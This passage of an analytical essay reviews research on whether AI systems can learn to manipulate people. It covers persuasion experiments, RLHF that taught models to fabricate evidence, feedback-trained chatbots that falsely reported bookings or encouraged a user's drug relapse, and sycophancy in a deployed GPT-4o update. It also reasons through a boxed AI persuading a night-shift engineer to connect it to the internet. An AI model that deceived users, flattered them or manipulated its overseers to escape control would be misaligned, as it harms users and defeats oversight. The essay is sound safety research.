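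The 74 mismatches don't show that GPT-5 produced beliefs it couldn't describe. One wrong answer in a set of questions counted as failing the whole set, and GPT-5 answered most sets correctly. In the acting version, a model could also choose its own route to the goal, which may have been simpler than the story in the question version. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions, may have made them better at problems presented in that form.

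The task is also easier than persuading someone. The characters go wherever the model sends them, have no wishes of their own and believe what they see. The model doesn't have to find out anything about them, because it decides what each one sees. In that respect the task is more like the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 did well. Slater and colleagues also found that models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, although GPT-5's results for the two were much closer.

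### Adding psychological tactics to a hidden goal

Another way to test whether psychological knowledge matters is to give a model some and see if it becomes more manipulative. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by having 233 participants discuss imaginary decisions with an AI assistant. The decisions concerned either spending money or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each had one good option and three harmful ones.

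Participants talked to one of three assistants. A neutral one tried to help them. A manipulative one had a hidden goal of moving them toward a harmful option. A third also had such a goal, plus a set of manipulation strategies from psychological research, such as charm and guilt trips.

In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. Sabour and colleagues report two figures for the neutral assistant, 28.3% and 35.8%, both far lower. In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3% with the hidden goal alone, 41.5% with the added strategies and 12.8% with the neutral assistant.

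The strategies may still have made some difference. The assistant with strategies had a larger effect on how participants rated the options in the financial decisions, while the one with only a hidden goal had a larger effect in the emotional ones. The strategies may also have made the manipulation easier to spot. In the financial decisions, 29% of participants who talked to the assistant with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who talked to the one without.

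A language model probably doesn't need a list of tactics because it has already absorbed them from human writing, so the experiment can't show that manipulation needs no psychology. The experiment does suggest that explicit instructions about psychology add little to what a model has already learned. A developer who leaves "use guilt" out of a system's instructions does not remove its ability to use guilt. However, the decisions in the experiment were imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own money.

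### What makes chatbots persuasive

If chatbots don't need to find out what people think, something else must make them persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It compared increasingly skilled human persuaders with AI, using several models newer than o3, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, been paid to research them for about eight hours each, and could win a prize of £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI models moved people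 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half to do it, while the AI had produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

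A 2025 study in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues had already found that giving people information was an especially effective way for a chatbot to persuade them, and that conversations with more checkable factual claims were more persuasive. The new experiments showed the same pattern. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human or AI made no clear difference.

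This is a correlation between group averages, and slowing the AI also made people feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less. But there is little sign that attention to the other person would have worked better. The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. We can't tell from these experiments how well an AI would do with such methods, because the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information.

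The MindGames results may seem to conflict with this because the study counted facts more narrowly. When Moore and colleagues controlled for who the persuader was, the number of facts disclosed did not predict success, and longer messages tended to be less successful in the second experiment. They counted only the nine facts supplied by the game, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted any claim that someone could check, which would include o3's artificial reefs.

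### Information or exploitation?

Most of this could be ordinary persuasion. If someone hears thirty good reasons to support a policy and changes her mind, nobody has exploited her. She may be better informed than if she had talked to a human campaigner who knew only three. Debaters are supposed to win with facts, and the people with assigned values in MindGames didn't make worse choices than a perfectly rational program.

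Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which weakens this reply. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

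The researchers offer three explanations for why more claims persuade more people, and their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the case. More claims might make it more likely that one suits the listener. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If the claims are true, the first two are mostly innocent. The third exploits a mental shortcut and would work even if nobody took in the arguments. The second would also let a persuader manage without a theory of mind, since a persuader who can produce 37 claims in 14 minutes has less need to find out which one the listener cares about.

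The assistants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment are harder to defend, because they had hidden goals and moved people toward harmful options. Someone who gives up a good option for a harmful one because an assistant was friendly has made the kind of mistake that Noggle regards as the mark of manipulation. The experiment shows that language models can manipulate people in conversation when told to. It doesn't show that they would do so on their own, or that their success depended on a model of the particular person.

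Conversations with an AI can also affect what people do. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with participants who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. But the effects of one conversation mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

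Persuasion by volume should concern advocates of human-blind AI, because it may require very little knowledge of people. A system with only engineering knowledge could submit a bridge design with dozens of technical claims, some of them wrong. If reviewers respond to the number of claims as these participants did, a bad design could win approval even if the system had no knowledge of how people are persuaded. Engineers reviewing a bridge should be harder to overwhelm, though, because they would have more expertise than survey participants and far more than 14 minutes to check the claims.

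## Does training on human approval teach a model to exploit its judges?

Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade people. Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings, and a persuasive answer may earn a high rating even if it is wrong. A chatbot might therefore learn to exploit its judges without being told to, much as a recommender system can learn to exploit its users by training on their clicks and watch time.

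### From ratings to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with people rating a model's answers or choosing the better of two. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because having people judge every answer would cost too much. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

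Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things: what developers want, such as correct answers; what people approve in the time they have; and what the reward model predicts people will approve. Training optimizes only the predicted approval. If hurried people tend to approve wrong answers that sound confident, their ratings will reflect that tendency, and the reward model will probably learn it. The language model will then shift toward confident wrong answers, although nobody instructed it to sound confident or explicitly scored it for confidence.

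Suppose raters approve 80% of right answers, with or without a quotation. They approve 40% of wrong answers without a quotation and 70% of wrong answers with one. A model that is right half the time would get 60% approval without quotations and 75% with them. If it learned to be right 60% of the time, still without quotations, its approval would rise only to 64%. Training would therefore favour quotations, real or made up, and all of the extra approval would go to wrong answers.

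### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real judges. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage several thousand words long and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more for being right and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

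For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's evaluations of arguments about similar passages and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because judges in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests.

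| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. The judges worked at least as hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and wrote slightly more tests for the later programs.

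The model already made up evidence before RLHF, but some of it was irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. One judge approved a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had fabricated. The programs it wrote after RLHF were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. In one pair of incorrect programs, the one from after RLHF passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The one from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

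Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### Problems with the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code for the reading task had cut the passages so short that an estimated 86 to 88% of them, based on a check using GPT-4o, no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage. When they reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

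This resembles the example of the quotations, except that accuracy could no longer raise the score. The model usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so only a better-sounding argument could raise the score.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to both a newer model and the reward model, and let the newer model reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. But unlike in their rerun of the original code, its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The cut passages therefore can't fully explain the original result, which may also have depended on the older model.

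The critics reran only the reading task with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the wrong answers their improved model still gave would have fooled more people than before. The programming task had milder problems. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to check. Wen's team told the critics that they limited the information on purpose, because human judges can't check everything either, but the original paper did not mention this.

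The reading experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give both models the information they need. It is better evidence about questions whose answers neither the model nor its judges can work out. On such questions, rewarding the model for approval led it to produce falsehoods that convinced people who had taken no part in the training.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, its responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with technically true statements). However, these measures of wording don't show how many people would be misled.

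### Behaving badly only toward users who reward it

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But users tell a chatbot a lot about themselves, and companies can also train it on users' feedback, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated what a chatbot might learn from this feedback.

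The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and used other language models to play its users and rate its replies. In each round, they counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to reply more as it had in the first group and less as it had in the second, then repeated the process with the new version.

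In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, hotel or restaurant for a user, but the booking system always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to discourage them from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to people who wanted permission for a harmful habit. After training, it told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medicine from work to sell was like a temporary loan. This behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training.

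The researchers then made most of the therapy users more sensible, so that they rated good advice more highly. Only a minority, called "gameable", still rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits. The chatbot had notes on each user, and the notes on gameable users described traits such as relying too heavily on its guidance. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

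Some invented ratings show how targeting gameable users can raise the average rating. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and good advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and good advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone gets an average rating of 2.14, and giving everyone good advice gets 7.94. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving the rest good advice gets 8.02, the highest of any policy, though only by 0.08.

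The chatbot could also learn to pick its targets using a trait unrelated to gullibility. In a version where half the users were gameable, the researchers removed the traits about gullibility and made gameable users like red and the others like blue. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible people. Williams and colleagues suggest that a note calling someone gullible may at first have made the chatbot more careful. In another version, the users' opening information didn't indicate who was gameable, so the chatbot could only find out by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

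Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

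The study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. The researchers chose what gameable users would reward, and real people who want permission for a bad habit may be less consistent. The study shows that a chatbot can learn to target even a small group of users if their ratings are predictable, but it doesn't show how common such groups are.

### What the models' reasoning disclosed

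Williams and colleagues also gave the trained therapy chatbot a "scratchpad" to write out its reasoning in before replying. It had not used one in training. At first it reasoned vaguely, claiming to act for the user's benefit without explaining how. The researchers got more detail with an extreme prompt that told the chatbot to keep asking why it had each goal until it reached "the root of my motivation".

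One test case was Pedro, a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and wondered whether a small dose would get him through the week. The chatbot urged him not to take any when the notes described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, but told him to take the drug when they described him as overly dependent on its guidance. In its scratchpad, the chatbot mentioned this dependence and the need to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy".

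The chatbot could therefore state part of what it had learned, which was which users to treat differently. Its reasons for doing so were much less believable. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. In one such response it reasoned that the doctors were wrong. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". In their analysis, they saw only one response in which writing out its reasoning led the chatbot to abandon harmful advice.

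Direct questions worked no better. When the researchers asked whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, the same chatbot said it never was. Models that had to explain a harmful reply afterwards tended to describe it as harmless, rather like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study.

The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply. Asking for the reasoning can also change the model's behaviour. One version of the booking chatbot typically made up details of a successful booking when it had no scratchpad, but stopped making things up when it was given one, though it still didn't mention the error.

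A follow-up, *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025), supports the general finding. Howe and Carroll trained reasoning models toward objectives that conflicted with rules the models received later. Motivated reasoning appeared in every setting. As training made it more common, it increasingly fooled monitors, which are models that check another model's reasoning for bad behaviour. Large reasoning models detected motivated reasoning about as well as people did, but companies often use smaller monitors because they are faster and cheaper.

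### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on users' feedback can cause problems in practice. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's behavior included flattery as well as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

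The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also reported that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

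Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch checks did not include a test for flattery, and the company went with the users' reaction. Users' approval affected both the training and the decision to release the model. OpenAI later promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

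Unlike the experiment by Williams and colleagues, this case involved real users. But in its account, OpenAI doesn't report how often the flattery changed what people did, or whether the model treated particular kinds of users differently. The case is good evidence that pressure for approval can make a deployed model more flattering, but much weaker evidence of the selective manipulation found in the simulations.

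### A new skill, or a new use for an old one?

All these models had learned from human writing before anyone trained them on approval, so they may already have known tactics such as flattery. Approval training may have taught them only when to use those tactics. If so, the results are little evidence about a human-blind system, which would have no such tactics to draw on.

This is the more likely explanation for the therapy chatbot. Its harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and the training method could find new behaviour only through random variation in what the chatbot already wrote. Encouraging someone's bad habit isn't difficult for a language model. The red and blue users show that feedback can teach a model something about its users that it could not have read anywhere, but the model learned only whom to encourage.

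In the programming experiment, the model is more likely to have learned a new skill. The reward at that stage of training came from running two easy tests, without human judgement. The resulting programs passed tests that students wrote later. A system that knew only about programs could in principle learn to write such programs from the same reward, without knowing that anyone would inspect its work. But the researchers had based the reward on how people check programs, so they had already supplied the crucial fact about people.

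A fairer test would separate how often a model manipulates people from how well it does so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures these separately, as "propensity" and "efficacy", in conversations about public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. To study the effect of training on approval, researchers could tell the original model to win approval by any means, then compare its success with the trained model's on the same judges. If the original did equally well, training probably changed only the model's propensity. If the trained model did better, it probably gained some skill, unless safety training had held the original back.

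In another test, researchers could give simulated judges a weakness that nobody has described, such as a tendency to approve wrong answers if they have exactly four paragraphs. A model could learn to exploit this weakness only from feedback. The researchers could then ask the model what makes its judges approve wrong answers. If it kept writing four paragraphs but could not explain why, it would have a tacit model of its judges.

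## How far does learned skill carry to new people and situations?

A model has to try other lengths many times to discover that its judges fall for four paragraphs. The manipulation people fear most offers little chance for such practice. Suppose developers keep a powerful AI off the internet, and its only way out is to persuade the engineer on the night shift to connect it. It has never dealt with this engineer, it has no records of anyone receiving such a request, and if he sees through the first attempt, he will probably report it.

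### What it costs to learn from feedback

Imagine that a shop is testing two messages, one of which leads to a sale 3% of the time and the other 2%. After a few hundred showings, luck could easily put the worse message ahead. To tell them apart reliably, the shop must show each message about *n* times, where

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. The 16 comes from two conventional standards. The test should detect a difference only 5% of the time if the messages are equally good, and 80% of the time if the real difference is *d*. To meet both, the difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck), and 2 × 2.8² is about 16. For these messages, *n* is 16 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 0.01², or 3,900.

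Testing a hundred messages would take about 390,000 showings. A platform with millions of users could do that in a day, but an engineer who read twenty messages a day would need 53 years to see that many.

A manipulator could accept weaker evidence. If it showed each message about 350 times, the better one would have an 80% chance of being ahead. Larger differences take fewer attempts to find. If one approach works half the time and another a fifth of the time, 40 attempts with each would be enough. But that is still 80 attempts on one person, and if the engineer has a 10% chance of noticing each one, the chance that he misses them all is about 0.02%.

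Learning takes more trials when people respond differently. If the shop has ten kinds of customer, it needs ten times as many showings, or 3.9 million, to find the best message for each kind.

### The case for explicit psychology

Learned skill may also fail when people or settings change. A rule such as "show a deadline" summarises what happened with certain people in certain circumstances. It doesn't explain why, so it gives no indication of when it will stop working. Dezfouli and colleagues' steering networks lost most of their effect when the researchers swapped which kind of learner each network faced.

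A manipulator's records cannot cover every kind of person. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts affect how someone responds to a request, such as whether he is tired, trusts his colleagues or fears his boss. These facts can combine in more than a million ways, so the manipulator will keep meeting new combinations. Someone who understands how each fact affects a decision can handle a new combination by working out what that person believes and wants. He also knows what to find out first, whereas o3 usually failed to find out the program's preferences when they were hidden.

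The night engineer might believe the AI needs a connection only to fetch a backup, and might want to finish before his shift ends. A manipulator that could discover both facts and build a plausible request around them would have a much better chance of persuading him than one that tried whatever had worked on shoppers.

The sceptic therefore has a good argument that a manipulator needs some way to combine facts about a person, but a weaker argument that it must be able to state them. A neural network can learn how each of the twenty facts affects people's responses, then combine the effects for someone unlike anyone in its records. Recommender systems already do something similar with their lists of numbers. So a skill can apply broadly even if the system can't state what it has learned. Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove what a system with such broad skill must contain.

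### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Conant and Ashby (1970) use "regulator" for anything that responds to a system to control the outcome, as air traffic controllers respond to aircraft. A salesman who responds to customers would count too. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when the outcome is always the same.

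Suppose the salesman answers annoyed customers sometimes with a joke and sometimes with an apology, and the two lead to different outcomes. He could make his results more predictable by favouring the response that leads to the more common outcome, so he isn't yet optimal. If he is optimal, all his responses to annoyed customers lead to the same outcome, so he can keep just one without doing any worse. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives one fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

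That is a much weaker result than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, although they consider these unnecessarily complex. A more serious problem, which Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, is that the mapping can be trivial, assigning the same action to every state. A salesman who gives everyone the same pitch would then count as having a model of his customers. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator could just copy the system's state and still count as a model of it.

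Predictable outcomes can also be bad. One commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tries to clean them succeeds only some of the time, while one that does nothing gets the same result every day and so counts as "good". Another commenter replied that "regulator" here means something that keeps things regular, and that the theorem doesn't imply the outcomes are desirable.

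Wentworth repaired the good regulator theorem by making the regulator store information about the system before it learns which of many tasks it faces. If every difference in the system would change the best action in at least one task, an optimal regulator has to store everything its observations reveal about the system. A salesman who uses the same pitch on everyone would therefore not be optimal across such a range of tasks.

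*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original theorem with one that covers more cases but requires less of the regulator. Whenever an agent succeeds at regulation, an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment, which it updates from what it senses. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. We could interpret a begging cat as believing that its owner hasn't fed it yet, without learning anything about what else the cat could get from people.

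### What broad competence implies

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a stronger result by considering agents that can achieve many different goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several quite different things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean estimates of how likely each state of the environment is to come next when the agent takes a given action in a given state.

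They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions to choose from and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, and they never change.

A goal is a sequence of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't choose its actions at random, but it assumes nothing else about how the agent works or was trained.

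Under these assumptions, an investigator can use the agent's choices to estimate any true probability *p*. The error is never more than

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For example, if *p* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and 0.07 for depth 101. Even if *δ* is 0.5, the error at depth 101 is at most 0.09. An agent that can handle long enough sequences must therefore contain accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails.

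Suppose a sales agent deals with hesitant customers, 30% of whom buy if the agent mentions a deadline. The investigator wants to recover that 30% figure from the agent. She asks it to mention the deadline to 20 hesitant customers and make either at most *r* sales or more than *r* sales. The agent must first press a blue button if it is aiming for at most *r* or a red button if it is aiming for more, so its first action reveals its choice. She repeats this with different values of *r*.

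| *r* | Chance of at most *r* sales | Chance of more than *r* sales | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 76% | Red |
| 5 | 42% | 58% | Red |
| 6 | 61% | 39% | Blue |
| 7 | 77% | 23% | Blue |

An agent that chooses well switches from red to blue when *r* reaches 6. The investigator divides 6 by 20 to get an estimate of 0.3. A less reliable agent may switch a little early or late, so the error depends on *δ*. Using more customers makes the estimate more precise but also makes the goal deeper.

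Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and that error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

A second theorem covers myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Even an optimal myopic agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because the agent only has to identify the best action. For example, a feed could put the right clip first every night using only a ranking of clips. The single-step tricks in the earlier sections may therefore require almost no model of people.

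A system with broad skill, by contrast, could reliably achieve many multi-step goals with people, such as winning a stranger's trust, then borrowing money, then getting an introduction to a friend. If the theorem applied to such a system, its choices would contain accurate information about how people respond at each step, and the sceptic would be right that broad manipulation takes a model of people. Richens and colleagues also conclude that training an agent to generalise widely is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, so a system is unlikely to acquire such skill easily.

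But the system might not be able to put its model into words. Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and they decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. The investigator in the example recovered the 30% by setting goals and watching which button the agent pressed, a method that would also work on an agent with no language.

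### Hidden minds and changing people

People don't fit the theorem's assumptions well. Someone who discovers a trick will respond differently next time, so the probabilities change. They may also never trust the manipulator again, in which case the manipulator cannot return to some earlier states. The assumptions fit a platform that serves a steady stream of similar strangers better than an AI that deals with the same engineer every night.

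A person's beliefs and desires are also hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully observe their environment, provided that *δ* is below one half. If the goals refer to hidden states, the agent's choices must still encode how those states change, but an agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe can be optimal without knowing the hidden world at all.

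A manipulator can observe purchases and clicks but not beliefs. A system could therefore become very good at getting people to buy things without tracking what they believe, much as Penn and Povinelli think chimpanzees deal with others using rules about behaviour. A system that could reliably give people particular beliefs would need to encode more about their minds, though it still wouldn't need to do so in words.

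The error bound is also least informative about rare events. If an overseer grants a certain kind of request 1% of the time, and the agent has a *δ* of 0.1 at depth 101, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore be competent across a wide range of goals without having learned whether this request ever works. This matters because a manipulator with a single attempt might depend on a rare lapse by an overseer.

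Richens and colleagues also show that competence in new environments requires strictly more knowledge than competence at new goals. Suppose a shop's system has learned that anxious customers tend to be in a hurry. It can achieve all its goals in that shop without knowing whether anxiety causes the hurry or the hurry causes anxiety. But it would need to know which is true to predict whether customers will still hurry in a shop where soft music keeps them calm. An unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar situation is more like a new environment than a new goal. This supports the sceptic's view that a manipulator needs to understand causes, but knowledge of causes can be tacit too.

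### Learning influence from recorded games

These theorems describe what a broadly skilled system must contain, not how easily it could acquire the skill. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tested whether a system could learn to influence people toward a new goal using only records of them pursuing other goals. They used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and earn points by cooking and delivering soup.

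The system learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of records and no further practice. The records came from 25 games between pairs of people. In 20 of these, both players only tried to score points. In the other five, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to the counters, and the partner didn't know this.

The researchers then changed the scoring. In one kitchen, a soup was worth double if the system's human partner delivered it, but the partner was still playing for the ordinary score. The system learned to leave a plate on the counter near the partner. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the records had used this tactic. The system had combined the behavior of players who put plates down on counters with that of others who picked up plates that happened to be nearby.

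In a second experiment, with new kitchens and new records, tomato-only soups were worth double. Hong and colleagues added a network that compressed the recent course of the game into a few numbers representing the partner's current strategy. They didn't tell the network what strategies people might have, but trained it to keep whatever numbers helped predict what would happen next. The system learned to block its partner's way to the onions, then return to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes.

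Ten people played with the systems in both experiments. The offline systems scored higher than systems that imitated the recorded players, and the version with the strategy numbers did best in the second experiment. To check whether that version was simply better at cooking, the researchers also paired each system from the second experiment with a program that always fetched onions, whatever its partner did. All the systems scored about the same with this program, so the best version's advantage with people came from changing what those people did.

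The strategy numbers are a tacit model of a particular person, which the system revised during the game. The system pursued a goal absent from the first set of records and, in the second experiment, adjusted to its partner without asking questions, which answers part of the sceptic's case. But only ten people took part, and they had no reason to resist a teammate. Standing in front of the onions is also open obstruction rather than exploitation of a hidden weakness. Hong and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the findings in more realistic settings such as dialogue.

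### Many people's records and one new person

The 53-year figure is for a manipulator that has to learn everything from the engineer himself. A system that has already learned from many people only needs to work out which of them he resembles.

Suppose a platform's records contain two equally common kinds of people: those who give in to urgent requests and those who become suspicious of them. The first kind answers ordinary messages within a minute 80% of the time, and the second kind only 20% of the time. If a new person answers three ordinary messages within a minute, the chance that he belongs to the first kind is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%. The system can learn this before it tries to persuade him. It may get only one attempt, but it can choose that attempt using what it learned from everyone else.

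Learned skill carries over to a new person only if that person resembles people in the records in the ways that matter. Someone whose job is to guard an AI may answer messages quickly because he is alert, and respond to an urgent request by phoning a colleague. A system that had learned from shoppers that quick repliers comply with urgent requests would be 98% sure that he would comply, and it would be wrong. Developers can make such mistakes more likely by changing overseers often, training them to expect manipulation and requiring a second person's approval for anything important. They could also withhold the records from the system, as advocates of human-blind AI propose, so that it can't learn from earlier victims.

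## Could a system kept away from human data still learn to exploit people?

Suppose developers withhold such records and all other human data, including conversations and ratings. They train a system to prove theorems, using rewards from a program that checks proofs. A step that would mislead a human reader earns no extra reward, because no reader affects the score. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the system has no incentive to influence anyone, since it can't raise its reward by changing a person.

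Dezfouli and colleagues' steering networks learned from records of choices, recommender systems learn from clicks, and chatbots trained on ratings learn from approval. Without human data or feedback, training doesn't push a system toward exploiting people, which is a good argument for human-blind AI. But most useful work is harder to separate from people than theorem proving is, so systems that do it can still be exposed to information about people or pressure to influence them.

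### Traces of people in other data

*Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that even a task that seems independent of people reveals a little about human motives, and calls the result an "implicit human model". A transit system has to suit its passengers, so its specification shows roughly how big they are, when they travel and how long they will wait. Kumar and Garrabrant also mention work by Shah and colleagues on inferring people's preferences from the state they have left the world in. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a room suggests that people have been careful to walk around it.

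Engineering data would contain many clues about people. Drawings of machines often include guards, warning lights and emergency stop buttons. A capable system might infer from these that people near the machines are easily distracted and can be injured.

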